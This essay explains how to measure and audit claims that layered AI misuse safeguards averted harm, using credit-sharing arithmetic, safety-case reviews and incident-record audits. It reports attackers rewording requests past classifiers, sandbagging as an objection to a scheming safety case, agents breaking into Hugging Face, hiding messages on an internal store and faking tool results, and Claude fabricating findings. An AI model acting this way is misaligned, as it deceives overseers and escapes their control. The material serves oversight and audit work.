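The calculation is shorter when any one of several layers is enough to stop an attempt. Whichever of them is introduced first gets all the credit for that attempt, and each is equally likely to come first, so on average they share the credit equally. The classifier therefore gets credit for all of the 9 attempts that only it would have stopped, half of the 9 that it shares with one of the other layers, half of the 36 that it shares with the other, and a third of the 36 that all three would have stopped. That gives 9 + 4.5 + 18 + 12 = 43.5 again.

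Server logs would give a different split, because real layers act in a fixed order. The classifier blocks 90 attempts, monitoring catches 5 of the remaining 10, and DNA screening catches 4 of the last 5. These figures also add up to 99, but they depend on that order. If the DNA companies somehow screened customers before they could use the chatbot, screening would stop 80 attempts instead of 4.

A checker can read the removal loss of the layer that acts last from the logs. Every attempt that layer stops has already got past the others, so each of its 4 stops passes the but-for test. For the earlier layers, the checker has to find out what the later ones would have done, for instance by showing the monitoring staff a sample of the blocked requests mixed with ordinary ones.

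### Match the figure to the question

All these figures are correct, but they answer different questions.

| Question | Figure to use | Classifier | Monitoring | DNA screening | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well does the layer work by itself? | Stand-alone rate | 90 | 50 | 80 | 220 |
| What do we lose if we drop this layer and keep the rest? | Removal loss | 9 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| How should the layers share the credit? | Shapley value | 43.5 | 19.5 | 36 | 99 |

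To say what the whole system achieved, a claimant needs only the total of 99, with no division at all.

The loss from removing a safeguard can look small. Removing monitoring alone lets only one more attempt in a hundred succeed, but that doubles the number of successes from 1 to 2. Removing DNA screening alone raises the number to 5, and removing the classifier alone raises it to 10.

A removal loss also applies only while the other layers stay in place. If the developer drops monitoring, the loss from dropping DNA screening rises from 4 to 8, and if it then drops screening too, dropping the classifier loses 90. Three managers who each drop one layer and rely on the other two could therefore take the total from 99 to zero, though each expected to lose no more than 9.

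Shapley values are a poor guide to such decisions. Monitoring has nearly a fifth of the credit, but if the DNA companies raised their rate from 80 to 90 per cent, the system would stop 99 attempts without any monitoring. If that improvement costs less than monitoring, the money would be better spent on screening.

These figures overstate the number of attacks averted, because most attempts would have failed anyway. If 3 of the 100 would have succeeded with no safeguards, the layers averted about 2.97 attacks, and the classifier's Shapley share is 1.3. This assumes the layers stop dangerous attempts as often as ones that would have failed anyway. People able to make a virus are probably better than average at evading a classifier, so the real total would be lower.

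### When every body publishes its stand-alone figure

Suppose the developer and the DNA companies each write an annual report. The developer's two layers together would stop 95 of the 100 attempts, so it claims to have averted 2.85 attacks. The DNA companies would have stopped 80, so they claim 2.4. A minister adds the two figures and announces that safeguards averted 5.25 attacks that year, although only 3 would have happened without any safeguards.

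Both reports calculate correctly, but each ignores the other's layer, so both count the attempts that either layer would have stopped. A checker can find the error by adding up every claim about the same harm and comparing the total with the no-safeguard baseline. If the total is above the baseline, at least one attempt has been counted twice. A lower total doesn't rule out double counting, because some bodies may not have published a figure.

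Publishing the overlap as well would fix this. The developer could write that its classifier would have stopped 90 of the 100 attempts, of which other layers would have caught 81. Readers could then see both the stand-alone rate of 90% and the removal loss of 9 attempts. The total should come from someone with access to every layer's results, such as a regulator, because an organization that runs only one layer doesn't know what the others would have caught.

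If each body published only its removal loss, the total would be 14, and a finance ministry might conclude that the three layers together achieve very little. That would be the opposite error, and it could be more dangerous if the ministry then cut all three.

### The argument for Shapley values, and two objections

The best-known argument for using Shapley values to share credit is *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The post compares Shapley values with counterfactual impact, which is the but-for test applied to people and organisations. Sempere describes his own attitude as "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship", but his examples are clear.

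Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to donate. If both give to one project that needs $2,000, it produces 15 units of good. If they give to separate smaller projects, each project produces 10 units, for a total of 20. The large project fails if either donor withdraws, so by the but-for test Alice and Bob can each claim all 15 units. Each therefore prefers the large project to a small one, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. Under the Shapley value, each gets credit for 7.5 units from the large project or 10 from a small one, so both choose the small projects and produce 20 units.

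The but-for test can also give nobody any credit. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time, so it would have existed even if one of them had never worked on it. Shapley values split the credit equally between them.

In another example, Sempere imagines ten people who each publish a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2, where the first copy does all the damage. That damage would have happened even if any one of them had held back, so none is to blame under the but-for test, while the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the blame.

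Withholding a model reverses the example. If ten developers withhold equally dangerous models, and a single release would cause the harm, each can truthfully say that releasing its own model would have caused it. The but-for test gives each developer full credit, while the Shapley value gives each a tenth. A checker should therefore ask a company that withheld a model how many others could have released one.

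Shapley values are the only way to divide credit that meets four conditions. The credit adds up to the total, equal contributors get equal credit, a player who never adds anything gets none, and the credit for two separate achievements is the sum of the credit for each. The last condition is why the earlier shortcut of dividing the attempts one by one works. The EA Forum's reference page *Shapley values* adds that organisations can count the same impact twice if they ignore what would happen if others stopped cooperating.

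One objection is that each share of the credit depends on who counts as a player. In the virus example, the developer runs both the classifier and the monitoring. As separate players, they get 43.5 and 19.5, a total of 63. If the developer counts as one player, it adds 95 when it comes before DNA screening and 19 when it comes after, so its share is the average, 57. Screening's share rises from 36 to 42, although no safeguard has changed. A developer that wants more credit can list its refusal training, two classifiers and account bans as separate layers.

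Sempere shows the same effect with a charity whose reminders lead 500,000 more people in an Indian state to get vaccinated. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 people if the government counts as one player, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten indispensable agencies. A claimant should therefore fix the list of players before calculating. Each player should usually be whoever can decide to keep or drop the safeguard, so a claimant dividing credit between organisations should count the developer as one player.

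Critics also object that Shapley values can mislead someone deciding where to give next. Suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to the large project and can't get it back. Alice's money would now add 15 units there but only 10 at the small project. A simple Shapley calculation still credits her with only 7.5 units for the large project. If she follows it, she will choose the small one, and the world will lose 5 units.

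Defenders reply that Bob is no longer a player because he has nothing left to decide, so his gift should count as part of the circumstances. With only one player left, the Shapley value equals the but-for figure. This resolves the objection to the method, but it also means that the but-for figure is the right one when everyone else's choices are fixed. In safety work those choices are often not fixed. For example, a DNA company may relax its screening if it hears that chatbots have become safer.

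The calculation also requires a figure for every combination of layers. A developer might test the seven combinations of three layers, but ten layers have 1,023. In practice, someone will measure each layer alone and multiply the miss rates, so the result is accurate only to the extent that the layers are independent.

### How chemical plants count their layers

The process industries, which include oil refineries and chemical plants, have long had to decide which safeguards to count. Their method is layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer* (Dowell, 2010) describes LOPA as a simplified tool for determining whether a plant has enough independent protection layers to meet its risk target in a particular accident scenario, and how much more protection it needs if not.

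In the virus example, the analyst multiplies the number of attempts a year, say 10, by each layer's miss rate. This gives 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 successful attempts a year, or one a decade. If the target is one a century, the system needs another layer that misses no more than 1 attempt in 10.

Analysts may include a safeguard in this multiplication only if it qualifies as an independent protection layer. According to the consultancy Primatech, it must at least be effective, independent and auditable, and analysts often misjudge which safeguards qualify. The key criterion is independence, which requires that the accident's cause not also disable the safeguard. For example, a pump that fails in a power cut can't count as protection against accidents caused by power cuts.

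A safeguard can also count as a layer in one scenario but not in another. DNA screening can help stop a novice who has to order a virus's genes, but not someone who already has the virus. The bird flu group that Anthropic described probably had samples, so only the classifier and monitoring could have stopped it. With the invented rates, those two layers would stop 95 per cent of such attempts, and the classifier's removal loss would be 45 per cent instead of 9.

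In a plant, safeguards that rely on people are the hardest to treat as independent. Chambers (2016), of Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, notes that an operator may both run the process and perform tasks meant to reduce its risk, so one tired person can weaken several layers at once. An AI company has the same problem if the employee who sets the classifier's threshold also reviews the accounts it flags. Chambers also warns that LOPA does not suit complex systems.

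Beedle examines cases where strict independence rules and cautious failure rates make a plant appear to have a large gap in protection that may not exist. This can lead a company to spend heavily for little or no reduction in risk.

In averted-harm claims, the strict rules can also exaggerate the credit due to one safeguard. If an analyst leaves monitoring out of the virus example because its independence is in doubt, the total falls slightly, from 99 to 98, which is cautious. But the classifier's removal loss doubles from 9 to 18, because the analysis now has one fewer backup. When a developer claims credit for one layer, a checker should therefore include every other safeguard that might have worked, even those too unreliable to count in a safety assessment.

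### Layers with a shared weakness

A common-cause failure can disable several barriers at once, and a shared weakness also changes how much credit each barrier deserves. Suppose the monitoring system uses the same AI model as the classifier, so that it catches only attempts the classifier would also have blocked. The layers still score 90, 50 and 80 when tested alone.

| | Independent layers | Monitoring catches nothing that the classifier misses |
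|---|---|---|
| Attempts stopped by all three | 99 | 98 |
| Removal loss: classifier, monitoring, screening | 9, 1, 4 | 8, 0, 8 |
| Shapley value: classifier, monitoring, screening | 43.5, 19.5, 36 | 42.3, 18.3, 37.3 |

Monitoring now adds no protection as long as the classifier is running. Only its removal loss shows this, since its stand-alone rate is still 50 and its Shapley value has barely changed. DNA screening does not share the weakness, and its removal loss has doubled.

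To detect whether the monitoring system shares the classifier's weakness, the developer has to test it on attempts that the classifier missed. It should catch about half of them if the layers are independent, and it will catch none if it shares the weakness completely.

That test is worth running when the layers are AI models, because they may fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues, who tested code from twelve AI models on 224 problems. Different models tended to fail the same tests, and a majority vote of five improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent. Other research it cites found that the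 errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable. These studies concern software rather than misuse filters, so they don't show how strongly the failures of two filters would be correlated.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) still argues for using several techniques rather than searching for one perfect technique, since no single one guarantees enough safety. This fits the figures above, where three layers with a shared weakness stop 98 attempts and the best single layer stops 90. But that advantage supports a claim about the whole system, and the developer can't use it to claim credit for each layer.

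### Attackers who adapt

All the calculations so far assume that attackers give up after one attempt. Suppose a blocked user keeps rewording the request, and each version has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting past the classifier. The chance that at least one of ten versions gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, so the classifier would stop only about 35 per cent of users who try ten times.

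Account monitoring may be what stops attackers from trying repeatedly. Suppose it catches half of all attempts by itself and also bans every user after one blocked request, and that banned users don't return. With monitoring, 1 of 100 attackers succeeds, as before. Without it, each attacker gets ten tries, so about 65 get past the classifier and about 13 of those get past DNA screening. Dropping monitoring therefore adds about 12 successful attacks, rather than the 1 it would add if each attacker had only one try.

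The removal loss of 1 was correct only if attackers behaved the same way after the change. To estimate the real loss, the developer can turn off the bans for a red team and count how many members succeed when they can keep trying. If banned users return with new accounts, monitoring helps less, and the developer should let the red team open new accounts too.

The division of credit also changes as attackers learn, for example when someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every request. Suppose the developer then takes a month to repair the classifier. During that month the classifier earns no credit, and monitoring and DNA screening stop 90 attempts in 100, with Shapley values of 30 and 60. If attempts arrive evenly over the year and the classifier works normally in the other eleven months, its Shapley value for the whole year is about 40 instead of 43.5. Displacement also changes the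 credit, because a user who gets the missing help from a rival's model avoids both of the developer's layers but may still have to order the DNA.

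## Put the claim before reviewers whose task is to refute it

A developer can divide the credit among its safeguards correctly and still be wrong about what they averted, because the calculation starts from the developer's own view of who the attackers were and what they could do. In an adversarial review, reviewers whom the claimant cannot dismiss look for the strongest case against the claim. They write down the rival explanations, decide what evidence would distinguish each one from the claim, and look for that evidence. They then publish their findings with any dissent and the claimant's reply.

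### Reviewers the claimant cannot dismiss

If a claimant can end a reviewer's contract or block publication, reviewers who want to keep their access may soften a draft without being asked. A regulator, a journal or a foundation should therefore choose the reviewers and agree on a fee that, as for the teams estimating a baseline, does not depend on the result. The reviewers should also be free to publish without the claimant's permission, with only dangerous or private details redacted.

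Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets some independence rules for outside reviews of its risk reports, in which the company rates the dangers of its models. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not be relatives, partners or housemates of its staff. They also shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. But Anthropic selects them, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints part of the company's board.

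The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information an outsider would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's officers, its board or the Trust decide whether the omissions are that serious. Since 29 April 2026, according to Anthropic, the Trust has been able to request a review of any risk report, but The Next Web notes that it did not request one for the August report. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the Trust should at least request one next time.

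Reviewers can be financially independent of the claimant and still need its permission to publish. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, as having no financial relationship with the company. Yet when METR reviewed part of the February 2026 risk report, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic used neither the veto nor its right to redact. It also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, which is a useful protection because outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

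### Write the rival explanations first

Suppose a developer bans a user who asked for help growing a bacterium that produces a toxin, and claims that the ban averted an attack. There are at least four rival explanations. Before the reviewers see the records, they should write down what they would expect to find under each one, so that they can't adjust their expectations to fit the evidence.

| Rival explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
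|---|---|---|
| No harmful intent | A grant or ethics approval that predates the requests | Purchases through a false company, or a list of targets |
| An incapable actor | Repeated failure at basic steps | Successful earlier trials |
| Another layer would have stopped the attack | A supplier had already refused the order, or police were already watching | The supplier had shipped the order and nobody had noticed |
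| The same help was available elsewhere | The user gets an equivalent answer from another model within days | Other models fail the same requests, and the project stalls after the ban |

The log entry recording the ban is equally probable under all four explanations, so it can't help to choose between them.

The figures in the next table are invented. In the example, reviewers learn that the user bought fermentation equipment through a false company and that no other available model could answer the requests. Each rival explanation applies only if those above it are false, so "another layer" covers only cases where the user was malicious and capable, could not have got the same help elsewhere, and would have been caught by some other safeguard.

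| Explanation | Probability at the start | Probability of the purchases if it is true | After the purchases | Probability of the model tests if it is true | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful intent | 40% | 10% | 13% | 50% | 13% |
| An incapable actor | 20% | 10% | 7% | 50% | 7% |
| The same help elsewhere | 20% | 60% | 40% | 10% | 8% |
| Another layer | 10% | 60% | 20% | 90% | 36% |
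| The ban averted an attack | 10% | 60% | 20% | 90% | 36% |

To update the probability of each explanation, the reviewers multiply it by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then divide by the sum of these products for all five explanations. After the purchases, the claim has a probability of 0.06 / 0.30, or 20 per cent. The purchases are strong evidence against innocent intent but only double the probability of the claim, because a dangerous user who could have switched to another model would have bought the same equipment. After the model tests, the main rival explanation is another layer of defence, so the reviewers should next ask suppliers and police what they knew before the ban.

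### Attack in both directions

The claim that nothing was averted needs evidence as much as its opposite does. In the example, it ends up 64 per cent likely, so reviewers who announced it as fact would be wrong about one time in three. A second team should try to refute it, with the same records and fee as the team trying to refute the averted-harm claim. Each team should answer the other's draft before either publishes.

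A dispute over an espionage campaign shows what happens without such a process. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an operation by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* summarises the company's account. The hackers posed as employees of a security company testing its own networks, and they gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, small tasks that it did not recognise as malicious. They targeted at least 30 organisations and stole sensitive information from several. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI performed 80 to 90 per cent of the technical steps.

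Independent security researchers doubted this because, in their experience, agents could not yet carry out long tasks without human help and were not much better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools. They also noted that the hackers had used common open-source tools that defenders already knew how to counter. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data, so some of the supposedly stolen information may not have been real.

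The researchers also lacked the details to check the account. Anthropic did not name the victims or explain how it had detected the attacks and linked them to China, whose foreign ministry denied that the country supports hacking. The article includes no reply from Anthropic to these objections.

Someone could have tested the objection that agents could not do this by giving the same version of Claude Code a practice network and counting how often a human had to step in. The objection is much weaker as a general statement now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, in July 2026, but that break-in doesn't show what an older model did in September 2025. The objection about missing details is as strong as it was. Anthropic could answer it without publicly naming victims by letting reviewers read the logs and speak to two or three victims in confidence.

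Even if every detail were confirmed, the account would show only that Anthropic interrupted a campaign that had already succeeded against several targets. To claim that it averted further thefts, the company would have to show that the hackers were still making progress against the remaining targets when it cut them off.

### What METR found in the February 2026 risk report

Developers also claim that a model could not have caused some catastrophe, in which case no safeguard averted one. Anthropic based its "very low" rating for automated research in February 2026 on the argument that neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor any of Anthropic's weaker models was capable enough. METR agreed with the rating but not with the argument for it, and its reasons are useful to anyone checking a claim based on expert judgement.

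For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers its internal review of the report, the questions from a staff survey, summaries of later conversations with some respondents, and some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The reviewers also drew on an earlier review, for which they had seen five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

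The survey mattered because most of the automated tests were no longer informative. On one internal suite of research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 cutoff. A score below that would have let Anthropic rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. The company therefore relied mainly on 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling, and reported that "none of the participants believed" it met the threshold.

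METR found that five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify their views but did not message people whose answers implied low risk, which could have biased the result. One of the five never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people thought the chance was below 50 per cent, some only after a conversation, and one did not say.

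The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40 per cent would have ticked the same box as 16 who thought it was 1 per cent, so the answers could not distinguish a serious risk from a tiny one. Staff also read that the survey was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading that referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and either adding an answer such as "below 1 per cent" or letting respondents enter their own percentage.

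The reviewers also challenged two steps in the reasoning. Anthropic assumed, without arguing for it, that dangerous automation would appear first in AI research. It also considered only full automation, although AI progress could speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the rating because its own tests supported it and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a field. That absence of reports is stronger evidence than most quiet periods provide, since many people were using the model and would have had good reason to publicise such a result. A checker who quotes the review should give both verdicts, because "METR agreed with Anthropic" and "METR found Anthropic's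 evidence inadequate" are both true, but either one alone is misleading.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a full draft on 14 April. It had written two versions of the review by 27 April. The later version drops two objections because METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to add that the survey question assumed only "modest" improvements in tooling. Neither correction would affect the rating, and both versions keep the objections to the survey's design and to the reasoning. Anyone who relies on the risk report should check whether their copy contains the corrections.

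A more important correction came in a part of the report that METR had not reviewed. The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic raised its assessment of the February risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The February report had not considered the contractors' platforms where the biology filters were off for eleven months. Reviewers who start from the claimant's text tend to miss what it omits, so they should first ask for a list of every place where the model runs.

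### Counter-cases against a Google DeepMind safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outside team criticised a safety case published by Google DeepMind and also built arguments against it. DeepMind had claimed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued that such harm would require both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances. In DeepMind's tests, the model did not have both.

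Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft, but otherwise the team worked only from published documents. Each member read the safety case alone and listed concerns before the group discussed it, so that the first person to speak would not set the agenda. The team also worked out for itself how a model used inside Google could cause severe harm.

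The argument fails if harm doesn't require both abilities, so the team looked for severe harm that had happened without stealth and found two cases in which one change got past ordinary controls. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

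The Knight Capital example is weaker than it looks, because Barrett and colleagues set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion and the firm lost less than half of that. The CrowdStrike outage exceeds the threshold. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a model could plan such harm, but they weaken DeepMind's premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause it.

The team then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments, with their own evidence, that the safety case does not justify using the model. In the first, they argued that the tests could not show that the model lacked the abilities, partly because nobody had ruled out that it was deliberately underperforming. In the second, they challenged the comparison with human employees because AI systems can work faster, produce more than people can read, and make the same mistake in every copy. In the third, they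 objected that DeepMind had tested only the product, whereas industries such as aviation and nuclear power also require evidence about the organisation that builds and runs it.

The reviewers used words instead of numbers to rate how strongly the tests supported the claim, because any numbers would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did badly on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. The invented percentages in the earlier example are open to the same objection, so reviewers who use numbers should try several sets and report whether the conclusion changes.

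Some of the most basic gaps were in definitions. DeepMind's paper does not define "severe harm", and the reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it as exploratory research. They judged the safety case by the stricter standard for a release decision, which may be unfair if it was only research. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and tests, and thought the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

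The team set out to show that the model was unsafe to deploy. This is a sensible way to review a safety case, because wrongly accepting a dangerous system usually does more harm than wrongly delaying a safe one. In a review of an averted-harm claim, neither error is obviously safer. People who wrongly accept the claim may pay for a useless safeguard and neglect a better one, and people who wrongly reject it may remove a safeguard they need.

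### What reviewers can do with public documents

In September 2026, outside researchers used only Anthropic's published material to review its finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. They agreed that the model probably had not crossed it, but identified several weaknesses in the evidence.

The finding depended heavily on the judgement of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. Those three saw the same model under similar conditions, so they may all have missed the same thing.

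In one automated test, people and the model analysed and designed RNA sequences. The people had up to two or three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on tool use and an allowance of one million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write). The reviewers priced that allowance at about $50 and an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. At those prices, someone who used the full time would have cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the model. Cost is a crude measure of effort, but the model might have scored better with a larger budget. Anthropic could check this by repeating the test with several budgets and publishing how the score changes.

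The reviewers also found that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, though it had given outside evaluators an early version to test for other risks, such as the model acting on its own. The reviewers found no new automated test for this threshold since May.

Reviewers who have only public documents can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, whether the comparisons were fair, and who did the assessing, but not whether the experts' judgements were recorded accurately or whether the company left out an unfavourable test. A second group working from the same documents couldn't check these things either.

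### Dissent, replies and consequences

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) argued that sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic published it alongside an internal review and one by METR, so readers could see the objections next to the claim. According to Bowman, both reviews disagreed with some details but accepted the conclusion, and the internal team had the same information as the report's writers. It took several attempts to work out what an outside organisation should ask for and which files it should see. The outside reviewers still had to take many of the company's answers on trust, and they acknowledged that their methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

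Publishing a reviewer's objections does not guarantee that the report will be changed to address them. Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model review a draft of its August 2026 risk report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The model also pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had redacted an important incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not expand the report to address them, citing a lack of time.

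The same review disclosed that senior staff had argued both for and against raising the company's misalignment rating. Readers would have learned more from a signed dissent by the losing side. The reviewing model and the report come from the same developer and may share some assumptions, so the model's agreement is weak evidence that the report is right. Human reviewers can share assumptions too, especially if they come from the same research community and worry about the same threats. A panel reviewing a claim that safeguards blocked a bioweapon should include a laboratory virologist, somebody who has investigated real attacks, and at least one person who had publicly doubted the danger beforehand.

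Time limits affect how much reviewers can find. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* calls for outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, but METR took 52 days to get from the first documents to its final drafts on a single section. By then, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. An averted-harm claim concerns the past, so its reviewers can usually take longer if the claimant keeps the records.

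The organiser can number each objection and publish it with the claimant's answer and any resulting change to the claim. If the claimant accepts that an actor's chance of completing the remaining steps was 10 per cent rather than 40, the probability of the whole chain falls by a factor of four, and the claimant has to weaken the published claim to match. If the claimant rejects an objection, it should give a reason and say what evidence would change its mind. The reviewers then decide whether the reply answers the objection, and any who disagree publish separate opinions under their own names.

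## Give auditors the raw incident records

Reviewers who see only a claimant's published account cannot check what it leaves out. Two American inquiries examined the files behind official claims of thwarted attacks, and both reported in 2014 that the files contradicted the claims.

### Plots that the files did not support

In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), American officials said the surveillance had helped thwart 54 terrorist plots. The figure combined two programmes. One collected call records in bulk from American telephone companies under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, and the other collected the communications of foreigners abroad under a law known as Section 702. That October the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, agreed at a Senate hearing that the 54 were not all plots and that only 13 had some connection to the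 United States.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board then examined the telephone programme. *Statement of David Medine* (2014), by its chairman, describes the Board as an independent agency that weighs counterterrorism against civil liberties. Its members received classified briefings and documents on individual cases. They found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation", according to the overview of their report reprinted in the law blog post *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014). In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

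The Board did find some value in the programme. The records gave investigators extra leads on people they already knew, though these largely duplicated the FBI's own work, and sometimes showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. Two members dissented, according to Free Government Information. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that the programme's worth could not depend only on whether it had already stopped an attack. She was defending a claim about lowering risk, which is weaker than a claim about 54 plots. The White House disputed the Board's view that the programme was illegal, but that did not address the Board's finding about the plots.

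In a separate report on the Section 702 programme in July 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) judged that the programme was valuable and had played a key role in disrupting specific plots. An auditor should therefore ask for a separate list of successes for each safeguard, because a combined list can make an ineffective safeguard look responsible for an effective one's successes.

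The CIA made a similar claim about its "enhanced interrogation techniques", which included waterboarding. It told the White House, Congress and the public that the best measure of the techniques was the plots they had thwarted and the terrorists they had helped capture. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) examined the 20 examples the agency had cited most often and most prominently. It found all 20 "wrong in fundamental respects", for one or more of three reasons (findings reproduced in Reuters' *U.S. Senate report on CIA practices*).

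| What the Committee found | Record that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| The success had nothing to do with what any such detainee had said | The file of the investigation that led to the success |
| The government already had the information from another source | Earlier reports from the CIA and other agencies |
| The detainee gave the information before the CIA used the techniques | Dates of the interrogations and of the reports on them |

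These are common ways for an averted-harm claim to fail. In the last row, for example, the supposed cause came after its effect, which nobody could have seen without the dates.

The agency replied that it had made mistakes but that the programme had been effective, and it denied having "systematically and intentionally misled" anyone, according to PBS's *The CIA Torture Report*. Its director, John Brennan, said that whether the techniques had caused detainees to give useful information was "unknowable". That is fair, since the link can't be tested, but it undermines the agency's earlier confidence as much as the Committee's. KEYT, an American television station, reports that six of the Committee's seven Republicans had "no doubt" that the programme had saved lives.

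*Minority Views*, by Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, defended several of the agency's examples and objected that the Committee had interviewed no CIA officers. The objection has some force, because an officer might explain an ambiguous cable, but interviews could hardly change the order of events, which the Committee took from the agency's own documents. KEYT reports that the Committee's work cost $40 million and took more than five years, covering about 6.3 million pages. An AI auditor will rarely have such resources, and so needs to know which records to request and how to sample them.

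### What to ask for

| Record | What an auditor can settle with it |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts and tool logs | What the user or agent tried to do, what the model supplied, and what happened after a refusal |
| Account links, such as shared payment details or devices | Whether a banned user came back under another name |
| Timestamps for each action | Whether the safeguard acted before or after the help arrived |
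| Internal messages | What staff knew, when they knew it, and whether any of them doubted the claim |
| The safeguard's settings on the day | Which filters were running, at what thresholds, and which users or tests were exempt |
| Cases the company did not publish | Whether the published cases are typical |

Incident records can be incomplete, as they were for the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' transcripts for METR and Redwood Research. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the investigators estimated the action times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They checked this method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

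Internal messages can show where staff missed a chance to intervene. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to agents that were using an internal software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI discloses this in its report, but an auditor would want the messages behind the advice, to learn what the staff believed the agents could do and who else heard about it.

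Records also disappear. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI replaced the software store with a fresh copy, which it says erased the messages on the board. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before that change. OpenAI also says it preserved the compromised version's storage, so a later auditor could ask whether the old messages survive there. The Senate study began because the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations, according to UC Davis' *Study of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*.

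An AI agent under audit may alter the evidence. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had made a tool appear to return a false result. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler ones. A developer can reduce this problem by writing logs to a system its agents cannot reach and giving an outsider a hash of each day's logs. It should also suspend routine deletion as soon as it suspects an incident, and certainly before it announces that a safeguard averted one.

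### Draw the files at random

Suppose a developer says that its classifier stopped many serious threats last year, and it has thousands of files on blocked users. Auditors can estimate how many of those files hold a serious threat without reading them all:

1. The company freezes a list of every file from the period, published or not, and gives the auditors a hash of the list.
2. The auditors then generate random numbers and use them to pick 200 files. Because the list came first, the company can't arrange it to suit the numbers.
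3. A clerk who takes no part in the classification removes the company's label from each file and mixes in some extra files whose correct classification is already known.
4. Two auditors classify each file separately, by rules they wrote beforehand, and a third settles any disagreement.
5. The auditors set the extra files aside, count the serious ones among the 200, and only then look at the company's labels.

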